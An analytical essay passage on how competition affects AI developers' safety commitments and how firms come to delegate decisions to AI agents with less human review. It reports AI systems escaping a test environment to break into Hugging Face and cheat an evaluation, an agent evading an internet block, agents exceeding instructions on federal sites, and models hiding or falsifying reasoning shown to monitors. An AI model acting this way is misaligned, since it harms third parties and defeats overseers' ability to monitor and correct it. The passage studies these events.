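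Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 to concentrate on safety. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the company's later belief in the "necessity of commercialization" as a sign that good intentions don't survive competition. According to Anthropic's own account, *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023), it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, to avoid speeding up progress in AI. It began to offer Claude to customers once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

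Anthropic kept a working model private for months before ChatGPT launched, then began selling one less than four months afterward. This is the closest available comparison of one developer's behavior before and after a rival's launch. ChatGPT seems to have changed when Anthropic released Claude, but it is less clear that it made Claude less safe, since Anthropic had almost a year to study the model before selling it.

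### Less time for safety tests

Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems smarter than people, resigned in May 2024 and complained that the company had put new products ahead of safety. Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that there was "no proven playbook" for reaching AGI and that "empirical understanding can help inform the way forward".

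Leike and Altman disagreed partly about method. If developers learn most about safety by watching products in real use, then releasing a product is a kind of safety work, and the two could disagree in good faith. Leike's complaint that the team had struggled to get computing power is harder to explain as a disagreement about method. In July 2023 OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be spread over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI never delivered it.

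The Financial Times reported in April 2025, citing eight people who knew OpenAI's procedures, that staff and outside testers had recently had only days to look for serious risks in the company's new models. Testers had six months for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were found only after two months. The newspaper's sources blamed competition from companies such as Google, Meta and xAI. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

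OpenAI's reply could be true, since a week of automated tests may find more than a month of manual ones, and a model that differs little from its predecessor needs less study. But if testers needed two months to discover some of GPT-4's abilities, testers given a few days would probably miss similar ones in a more capable model. That same month, METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, wrote that it had tested OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time.

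The timing is also consistent with competitive pressure, since GPT-4 had no close rival when OpenAI tested it and o3 had several. But many other things changed in those two years, including the frequency of releases and the kind of model being tested. The newspaper's report is the best evidence that competition has shortened safety tests, but it relies on anonymous accounts of two points in time at one company.

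### Promises that depend on rivals

By 2025 most frontier developers had published safety frameworks, documents that list dangerous abilities a model might acquire and the safeguards each would require. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features these frameworks share, including a commitment to stop deploying or even developing a model if a dangerous ability emerges before the safeguards are in place. A company has the most to lose by stopping when a rival is close behind.

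OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company rewrote in April 2025, sets two thresholds. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also requires safeguards during development. A group of senior staff recommends what to do, and OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendation.

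The framework also contains an exception. OpenAI wrote that if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the rival had released such a system, judge that weakening its own safeguards would not meaningfully add to the danger, and announce the change. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, which it said was to avoid a race to the bottom.

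The exception has a reasonable argument behind it, because if a terrorist can already get help from one model, a second adds less danger than the first did. But suppose, to use invented numbers, that a reckless developer blocks only 20% of dangerous requests. OpenAI could then meet the last condition by blocking 30%, and so could any other company with the same rule. Everyone else would be measured against the least careful developer. The condition about added danger guards against this, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met that condition.

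In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a safety promise when it released the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The original policy, from September 2023, committed the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, as quoted by PC Gamer. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the promise covered both development and deployment.

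Anthropic attributed the change to "a collective action problem". It wrote that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and more careful companies could no longer contribute to safety research. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from its recommendations for the whole industry, about which it wrote, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement.

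This is the clearest documented case of a developer weakening a safety promise because of its rivals, and Anthropic's reasoning is almost the same as the 2023 Overview's. But Anthropic added that the situation it described "has not yet arisen". It acted on a forecast of what competitors would do, so outsiders can't check its reason against anything a competitor had done.

In an appendix to the policy, Anthropic still commits to delaying a highly capable model as needed in two cases. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when all competitors with such models can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Neither condition holds in a close race with even one careless competitor. Anthropic has therefore promised to wait when waiting would put it at little disadvantage,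 much as the leader in Armstrong's model takes every precaution only if its lead is large enough.

The revision also added some commitments. Anthropic now has to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and it promised to make a serious effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it was better and Anthropic could adopt it at similar cost. It also publishes a list of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". Outsiders get more information about the risk but less assurance that Anthropic will stop because of it. By July 8, 2026, Anthropic had revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) four more times and kept the appendix on competitors.

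Competition was not the stated reason for every change:

| Date | Change | Reason the company gave | Did it mention rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic allowed six months of improvements to a model, instead of three, before a full new assessment | Frequent tests were crowding out thorough ones | No |
| March 2025 | Anthropic dropped a promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | The promise added needless complexity | No |
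| April 2025 | OpenAI allowed itself to adjust safeguards after a rival's unsafe release | Such a release would raise the danger whatever OpenAI did | Yes |
| May 2025 | Anthropic stopped requiring its current security standard to stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and the main threats did not depend on theft | No |
| February 2026 | Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause alone | One careful developer cannot make the industry safe | Yes |

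The reasons that don't mention rivals may be honest. But Anthropic made the May 2025 change eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it held to that security standard. The argument about insiders could be right, but a launch planned for the following week would still have given Anthropic a motive to find it convincing.

In July 2026, Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* reported on a third-party review that found leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. Anthropic, however, announced and explained its February revision. Competition may not be the cause of the retreat. The headline attributes it to self-policing, and a monopolist free to police itself might have relaxed its rules too.

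Earlier ratings show how much companies under similar pressure can differ on safety. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, published grades from a panel of experts. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, xAI and Meta a D, and the Chinese developers Zhipu and DeepSeek an F. None scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The low scores are consistent with a race to the bottom, but the spread suggests that managers still have considerable freedom to choose how careful to be.

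### The pauses of 2026

The best contrary evidence comes from OpenAI, which stopped work on some of its most advanced models several times in 2026. In July it described a model it had trained for long tasks and given to a limited number of its staff. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model failed in new ways that the company's tests had missed, so the company paused access and built new tests.

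The same month, it emerged that OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an internal evaluation. OpenAI stopped using its frontier models in research systems where they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. On August 7, it concluded that its next model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, on the latest models the company meant to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

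OpenAI wrote that the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had also moved resources to safety. OpenAI stopped without any agreement that its rivals would do the same, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a company in a race cannot risk stopping.

The delay to OpenAI's products seems to have been short. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, confirmed that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company prepared to release the model with stronger safeguards. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that by September 11 customers were using Astra so heavily that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.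 Demand had left OpenAI short of computing power at most five weeks after the first official suspicion that the model was critically dangerous.

Anthropic did not follow OpenAI's August pause. It argued that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic was using safety as a selling point, and its claim was bold because less than three weeks earlier, news had broken that Claude models had hacked three companies during tests. Later, the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that Anthropic had responded to these incidents by moving about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and pausing nonessential training.

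OpenAI's second training pause followed an incident on September 20. An AI agent assigned to find information used a gap in the filtering to get around a block on internet access and contacted a public chatbot. The alarm went off within 15 minutes and reached reviewers three minutes later. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its newest models and permanently abandoned that training run, but ChatGPT stayed online.

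*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing other incidents in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. The company promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Lawmakers and experts were urging AI companies to slow down, but President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", so the White House did not force the pause.

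OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates this pause from September 20 to October 1 and describes the safeguards the company has adopted since. OpenAI now trains frontier models without a live internet connection. A research job must stop producing output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

One training pause lasted two weeks and the other eleven days, and both came after something had gone wrong. Pausing this way is less cautious than promising to wait until safeguards are ready, but more cautious than we would expect if companies cared only about racing. In Gan's model, even racing companies will wait if the delay removes enough danger, and a company whose own AI model has just broken into another firm may well decide that it does.

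OpenAI's executives also took competitors into account. In September, Altman told staff about a possible voluntary pause coordinated with other AI companies. Coordination would be unnecessary if pausing alone carried no disadvantage. At the end of November, Altman and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition "drives progress, gives people choice, and helps prevent a concentration of power". They also argued there that a company holding back on its own can lose ground, and described OpenAI's pause as a competitive disadvantage, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

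### Unreleased models and the fears of employees

By November 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had models far more powerful than the ones they sold. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. It reported that many employees no longer believed anyone could safely release the strongest models. In internal tests, these models had been difficult or impossible to contain, and some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for human monitors. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

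Employees who knew what a release would involve told Mills they feared executives would put profit before safety. Several thought their executives no longer understood how serious the risks were. An OpenAI spokesperson answered that new safety requirements could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might hold back "even when it costs us" and added that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

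The anonymous sources were predicting what executives would do, not reporting what they had done. The companies had kept the models back, whereas the early-release argument implies that they would release them early. A careful company would also keep its models back whether or not it had rivals.

A company that holds back a model can still compete. It can train its next model and use the unreleased one for its own work and publicity. An Anthropic mathematician, for instance, used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. An unreleased model can also still be dangerous, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," the Anthropic spokesperson said. The 2023 argument focuses on companies that release AI too early, but the worst incidents of 2026 happened before release, during training and testing. Pressure to train quickly could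 therefore cause harm even at a company that doesn't rush its releases.

Former employees have given similar warnings under their own names. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 over safety and now directs the AI Futures Project. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), he doubted that anyone could scale AI safely and described companies full of conflicted staff who ask whether they should stop. The article also describes pressure from the stock market, since a company preparing to sell shares at an enormous valuation needs steadily better models to justify that price. Shareholders would press a monopolist for growth too, but it could take longer to deliver.

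### Competition and its rival explanations

Competition best explains the changes that companies themselves attributed to it. Anthropic dropped a promise that had been in its policy for more than two years and cited its rivals' likely conduct as the reason. It could have invented a more flattering reason, such as better safeguards that made the promise unnecessary. But blaming a collective action problem also spares a company some criticism, so the statement is good but not conclusive evidence that competition caused the change.

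Honest disagreement about risk explains part of the companies' record on safety, including the argument over whether to learn from products in use and perhaps the smaller changes to Anthropic's policy. People inside the same company disagree about whether its strongest models are fixable, even though they face the same rivals. But disagreement alone would give companies no reason to make their safeguards depend on what competitors do, as Anthropic's policy does by making the decision to wait depend on how far behind its competitors are.

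The accidents of 2026 look more like the result of poor organization. OpenAI had intentionally left safeguards off during the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and its monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. Before July, OpenAI had monitored only the work it considered riskiest. Anthropic's models got out during tests with an outside partner because someone had misconfigured the network isolation. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan of GovAI, who said that models inside AI companies often haven't gone through much safety testing and that the companies' published tests may not represent how people use the models. Hurry makes such mistakes more likely, but organizations without rivals make them too, as happened at Chernobyl.

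*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this and says the team still exists. Until someone establishes what happened, the report is weak evidence of how OpenAI treats safety.

Warnings can also be good for business, because a company that calls its model critically dangerous is also telling customers and investors that the model is very capable. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reported Altman as saying that the shift toward safety would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence that US companies were developing AI responsibly. That reason is partly commercial, since the company needs the trust of both customers and regulators. The September shortage of computing power may even have made a pause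 in training cheaper, if the idle chips could serve paying customers.

Still, advertising is a poor explanation for the record as a whole. OpenAI and Anthropic admitted that their models had hacked other companies, which they would be unlikely to invent for publicity, and OpenAI abandoned a training run it had already paid for. The employees who spoke anonymously to Mills did not help their employers sell anything. In September, Anthropic's alignment lead wrote that "the speed of development is quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", which someone trying to sell Claude would be unlikely to say.

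### Figures that would separate the explanations

Data from the companies could settle more of this than further statements from executives. For each new model, a company could publish the number of days between completion and release, the hours spent testing the finished version, and the share of computing power and staff devoted to safety. If testing time fell whenever a rival was about to launch and recovered when the rival fell behind, competition would be the likely cause. A steady decline unrelated to rivals' launches would be more consistent with improved automation, especially if the tests found as many faults as before. If accidents continued at companies with plenty of time and money for safety, the cause would more probably be how those companies were organized.

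Only fragments of such data are public. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. This isn't the share of OpenAI's whole budget that goes to safety, and there is no earlier figure to compare it with. The Financial Times gave two rough testing times for one company. Gan had to assume a figure for safety research.

Some of the gap could close soon. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how OpenAI has admitted four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, under rules that cover interviews with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. These evaluators would be well placed to record how long each test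 took and who decided to end it. They would need the same access at Anthropic and Google to find out whether one company's tests get shorter when another is about to launch.

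## Why firms hand decisions to AI

The dependence argument is that competition pushes firms to keep delegating decisions to AI until nobody can effectively check what the systems do. It applies to every firm that uses the most capable AI systems, not just the few that develop them. Firms usually delegate in small steps, each of which could seem sensible to a careful manager.

### From drafting to no review

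An online furniture shop that receives thousands of refund requests a week might start by having an AI system draft each reply while an employee decides whether to pay. The shop saves writing time and misses very little, because the employee still reads what the customer wrote. The main danger is that an employee who starts from a draft may overlook other answers.

Later the AI system proposes a decision and the employee approves it. This is much faster, because the employee reads a one-line proposal ("refund $300, table damaged") instead of the whole file. But the employee sees only the system's summary of the case. If the summary omits that the customer has reported four damaged tables this year, the employee has no reason to question the refund.

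Approval can also become a formality. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), which proposes ways to assess AI agents in finance, points out that an agent whose proposals people approve automatically has more autonomy in practice than the firm's policy states. It recommends measuring how long approvals take, how often reviewers change or reject a proposal, and whether they notice wrong proposals planted as a test.

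The shop may then stop approving each refund and have an employee check a sample. Customers get an immediate answer, and the shop's labor costs hardly grow with the number of requests. The shop can still estimate how often the system makes common mistakes, but it will probably miss rare ones. If the system makes one serious mistake in every 1,000 decisions and the shop checks 500 decisions out of 50,000, about 50 serious mistakes occur, and there is a 60% chance that the sample contains none of them.

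Finally, nobody checks the AI's decisions, which saves the shop the last of the wages. The shop then learns about mistakes only from complaints and its accounts. Complaints give a skewed picture, because a customer who wrongly gets nothing will probably complain, while one who wrongly gets $300 probably won't.

Some software offers similar steps as settings. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system whose AI agents help scientists run computations, an agent set to "assist" only proposes changes. At "approve", the default, it needs the user's confirmation for riskier actions, and at "autopilot" it acts without asking. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents already in use and found that 6 often work with no human involvement during a task, starting when an email arrives or a database changes. Twelve either gave users no way to monitor usage or only notified them when they reached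 a limit.

### When review stops paying for itself

A simple rule shows when a firm that considers only its own costs will stop reviewing. It drops review when the cost per decision is greater than

*error rate × share of errors caught × loss per error × share of the loss the firm bears*.

This product is the average loss that review prevents per decision. Suppose a review costs the shop $2 of an employee's time. The AI system gets 2% of decisions wrong, the employee catches half of those errors, and each error that gets through costs the shop $300. Review then saves 0.02 × 0.5 × $300 = $3 per decision, which is more than the $2 it costs, so the shop keeps reviewing.

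Now suppose that half of the errors are refunds that the shop wrongly refuses. Customers bear those losses, so every $2 the shop spends on review saves it only $1.50. The shop drops review, even though that $2 would have prevented $3 of harm in total.

A better AI system can have the same effect. If the shop bears the whole loss but errors fall from 2% to 1%, review is again worth $1.50 and the shop drops it. The shop saves the cost of review, but 1% of decisions still end up wrong, the same share as with the old system and a reviewer.

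The share of errors that people catch is harder to guess, and recent experiments disagree about it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment. Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for writing software, and it can ask the user to approve each action. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

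*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) found people more alert. In its initial sample, 34 participants approved or refused an agent's actions one at a time, including seven that went beyond what the user wanted. They refused 60% of these.

In the refund example, review is worth its $2 cost only if the employee catches more than a third of the errors. A firm would keep review at a 60% catch rate, where it is worth $3.60, but drop it at 13.6%, where it is worth 82 cents. Anthropic's testers knew they were in a study and weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had a product to promote. But its testers faced one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, which is closer to real work than showing each person seven dangerous commands.

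The product, an automated check, blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused only 6 commands that the check would have allowed. If the shop had an equally good check and its employees added as little to it, their review would be worth about 3 cents per decision. Even a perfect reviewer would be worth only 66 cents per decision, because the check would already have caught most of the errors.

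The rule assumes that a firm knows its error rate, which it learns largely by reviewing decisions. If errors rose from 1% to 3% after a change in the shop's products, reviewing each decision would be worth $4.50, but a shop that had stopped checking wouldn't know. Its employees may also have lost some of the skill they need to review well. Checking one decision in 50 would cost only 4 cents per decision, so even a selfish firm has good reason to keep checking samples.

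An average loss can also hide a rare disaster. Imagine a chemical warehouse where 1% of decisions are wrong. Most errors cost $300, but one error in 10,000 costs $10 million. If reviewers catch half of each kind, review is worth about $6.50 per decision. But a company that owns only $500,000 can't lose more than that, so review is worth only about $1.75 per decision to the company. If review costs $2 per decision, the company will drop it.

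### What a rival adds

The rule doesn't depend on competition, so a monopolist would drop review under the same conditions. Competition matters when a firm wants to keep more review than the rule justifies. For example, if the shop bears half the loss, its managers may still want to keep review to protect customers from wrongful refusals. The shop would then spend $2 per decision to save $1.50, a net cost of 50 cents.

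Suppose human review costs a firm 50 cents per decision. A monopolist can pay that out of its profits. But if a rival stops reviewing and cuts its prices by the same amount, a firm that still reviews must match the cut or risk losing sales. A firm that makes $5 in profit per decision can afford to match it and keep reviewing, but one that makes 40 cents can't.

A rival that skips review can charge less, but this is less of a threat when review saves more than it costs. If review costs $2 and prevents $3 in losses, a rival that skips it and bears all its losses is $1 worse off and must eventually raise its prices. The danger is that the losses may not appear until a year later, after the rival has taken the careful firm's customers.

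A profitable review can become unprofitable when a rival answers faster. Suppose the shop's employees take a day to answer, a rival's AI system answers immediately, and 1% of the shop's customers leave because of the wait. If each customer is worth $150, the delay costs an average of $1.50 per decision. Review now costs $3.50 in total, more than the $3 it saves, so the shop drops it, even though the AI system makes as many errors as before and the employees catch as many. A monopolist could have kept its reviewers because its customers could not switch to a faster rival.

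### Trading faster than people can follow

Financial markets have the longest record of firms handing decisions to software under pressure to act faster. Most trading programs followed fixed rules and were much simpler than today's AI agents, so they are better evidence of firms' incentives than of how AI will behave.

By the late 2000s, high-frequency trading firms, whose programs trade within tiny fractions of a second, had taken over most market making. Market makers constantly offer to both buy and sell, so others can trade whenever they want. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) reviews evidence that automation helped investors by narrowing the gap between buying and selling prices.

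It also started a contest for speed. Suppose a market maker offers shares at $10.00 and news suddenly makes them worth $10.05. Its program must withdraw the offer before a rival's program buys at the old price. If it is too slow, the market maker loses five cents a share. Each firm can gain by buying faster equipment, but once both have bought it, neither is ahead and both have lower profits than when they were slow. Aldridge cites a study of the London Stock Exchange that found such races are frequent and last only microseconds. No firm could compete in them if a person had to approve each trade, however valuable that review might be.

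In the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. According to a joint report published that September by the two federal market regulators, a mutual fund company had started a program to sell $4.1 billion of stock index futures, contracts whose value follows the market. The company had set the program to sell in proportion to recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency firms bought some of the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading increased the volume, so the program sold faster.

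The crash took minutes, and at its lowest point the Dow Jones Industrial Average was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, for the day. Some shares sold for a penny. Aldridge notes that high-frequency firms amplified the crash as willing buyers disappeared, but did not trigger it. The selling program had followed its instructions, but nobody at any of the firms had foreseen how the programs would respond to each other, and investigators needed almost five months to explain what had happened.

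An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange helped end the crash by stopping trading in the contract for five seconds, after which buyers returned and prices began to recover. After the crash of 1987, US markets had introduced *circuit breakers*, rules that halt trading after a large price move, but the market-wide ones did not trigger in this crash. Regulators soon added pauses for individual shares, and in 2013 they lowered the first market-wide threshold to a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, this rule halted trading for 15 minutes on four days.

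Circuit breakers restored some human control without making people approve trades again. They give traders time to find out what is happening, and they stop every firm at once, so none loses business to a rival by pausing. But they respond to sharp price moves, so they may not stop a program that does great damage in a calm market. In August 2012 a faulty software update at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders and cost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent employees 97 automatic emails referring to the error, but nobody acted on them.

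Exchanges can also make speed less valuable. IEX, a US exchange, delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds. Some markets hold frequent auctions, which collect orders over a short interval and fill them all at one price, so traders gain nothing by getting an order in slightly earlier. But prices can't respond to news between auctions. When Taiwan replaced these auctions with continuous trading in 2020, shares in small and midsize companies became easier to trade and their prices became more accurate.

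Trading is also unusually easy to stop, since exchanges close every night. A hospital or an electricity grid that depended on AI could not simply shut down for 15 minutes while people worked out what had gone wrong.

### How many firms use AI

Most US firms don't yet use AI even for drafting. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, and that 20% to 23% expected to use it within six months. Such expectations have been fairly accurate. At the beginning of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and a Federal Reserve note (2026) found that adoption at the end of June was in line with this. Figures from before and after November 2025 aren't directly comparable because the Census Bureau began asking that month about AI use in any business function,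 not only in producing goods or services.

The result depends heavily on what researchers count. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* uses the same survey to separate large firms from small ones, while Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares it with a survey of individuals:

| Group | Period | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| All US firms | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% |
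| All US firms, weighted by number of employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Very large firms in information, professional services and finance | November 2025 to January 2026 | 50–60% |
| Individuals using generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% |

There are many small firms, and they adopt AI less, so surveys that count firms show slower adoption than surveys that count workers. Among firms that use AI, 57% use it in three or fewer business functions. These surveys also don't measure how much decision-making firms hand to AI. A firm counts as a user whether its employees ask a chatbot to edit their emails or an AI system sets all its prices.

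### Agents that act without approval

The best measurements of delegation come from programming, where firms have adopted AI agents fastest. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions. People with 750 sessions of experience did so more than 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Many of them seem to have switched from approving each action to watching for problems, which may be a better use of their attention.

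Among Anthropic's business and developer customers, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of the actions AI agents took on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on complex ones. Approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them. Still, only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible, and Anthropic concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than users were giving them.

By the summer, Claude Code users were approving 97% of the agent's requests, and a quarter of sessions started with the approval requirement switched off. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for whole tasks. People evidently review when a question is worth their attention, so a firm might get more useful review by asking for a few important approvals than by asking for hundreds of trivial ones.

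Removing approvals exposes a firm to harm when an agent makes a mistake. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, users had allowed every action in advance, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31 reports, the agent asked for approval but showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files.

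On August 14, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans, and at the end of October it began doing the same in most other Claude apps. The software developer Simon Willison agreed on his blog that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't make them safe (Willison, 2026). He also pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through, and called for more independent testing.

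Anthropic reported that business customers who used the check completed about 25% more code changes. Among sessions its safety system flagged, 2.4% of those with the check contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. Users chose their own settings, so both differences could partly reflect who chose the check and what they used it for.

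Here, unlike in the furniture shop, an AI system takes over the checking as well as the work. If Anthropic's figures hold in ordinary use, the automated check stops far more dangerous actions than people do. But fewer people see those actions, and a checking system from the same developer may miss the same problems as the agent. Some users still review decisions that affect others. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* runs three or four agents at once with the automated check but still reviews work that affects other teams.

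### Code and research at the AI developers

AI companies have delegated more of their work to AI than most of their customers have. Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's Claude Code, said in January 2026 that AI had written all of his code for more than two months (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*). According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its software in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025.

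The typical Anthropic engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. The share of code that AI writes is no better a measure. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* notes that nobody knows how to calculate from that share how much faster engineers work.

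An automated reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code before the company adopts it. Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. One employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Anthropic also expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. Delay would then do much more harm than in the refund example, because each hour of review would hold up the company's next model as well as a customer's answer.

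AI agents have also begun to run experiments. In a project Anthropic published in April 2026, agents studied whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They looked for methods that would close the gap between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. But their result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen both the problem and the scoring method.

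Choosing what to do next is harder to automate, though that may change. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked its Claude models what they would have done instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session had turned out, judged the answers. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 beat it 64% of the time. The models improved quickly on this test, but it can't show that Claude has better judgment than the researchers overall, because it used only moments when people had chosen badly.

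### Does a firm that refuses AI go out of business?

According to the dependence argument, firms without AI will lose to those that have it, as clothing makers with hand looms lost to those with industrial ones. But even industrial looms took decades to replace hand looms. Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785, and Britain still had more than 200,000 handloom weavers in the cotton trade around 1830.

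About four in five US firms don't use AI, and they are still in business. This is weak evidence against the prediction, because AI agents have been useful for only a short time and many of these firms are in trades where today's AI makes little difference. A better test would follow similar firms with and without AI for several years and count how many in each group closed.

The closest comparison is with industrial robots. In *Competing with Robots* (2020), Daron Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Pascual Restrepo studied 55,390 French manufacturers, of which 598 adopted robots between 2010 and 2015. The adopters became more productive and hired more people, but their competitors shrank, and employment fell overall. This supports the claim that adopters take business from firms that hold back, but it doesn't show that competitors had to buy robots or close. Firms that were already growing may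 also have been more likely to buy robots.

The pressure also depends on what a firm sells. A software company whose rivals release 25% more code may have to respond quickly. A restaurant can probably ignore a competitor's AI bookkeeping for years, because bookkeeping is a small part of its costs and diners don't choose a restaurant for it.

### The case for slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. Developers have to turn new AI models into useful products, and the organizations that adopt them have to retrain staff, rewrite procedures and satisfy regulators. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and the flow of work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to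 be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous.

They also argue that firms have commercial reasons to keep AI under control, because a poorly controlled system makes too many costly errors to be worth using. They expect more jobs to consist of supervising AI. The review rule supports their argument as long as errors are frequent and the firm pays for them. It supports their argument less when other people pay, or when errors become so rare that review no longer saves money.

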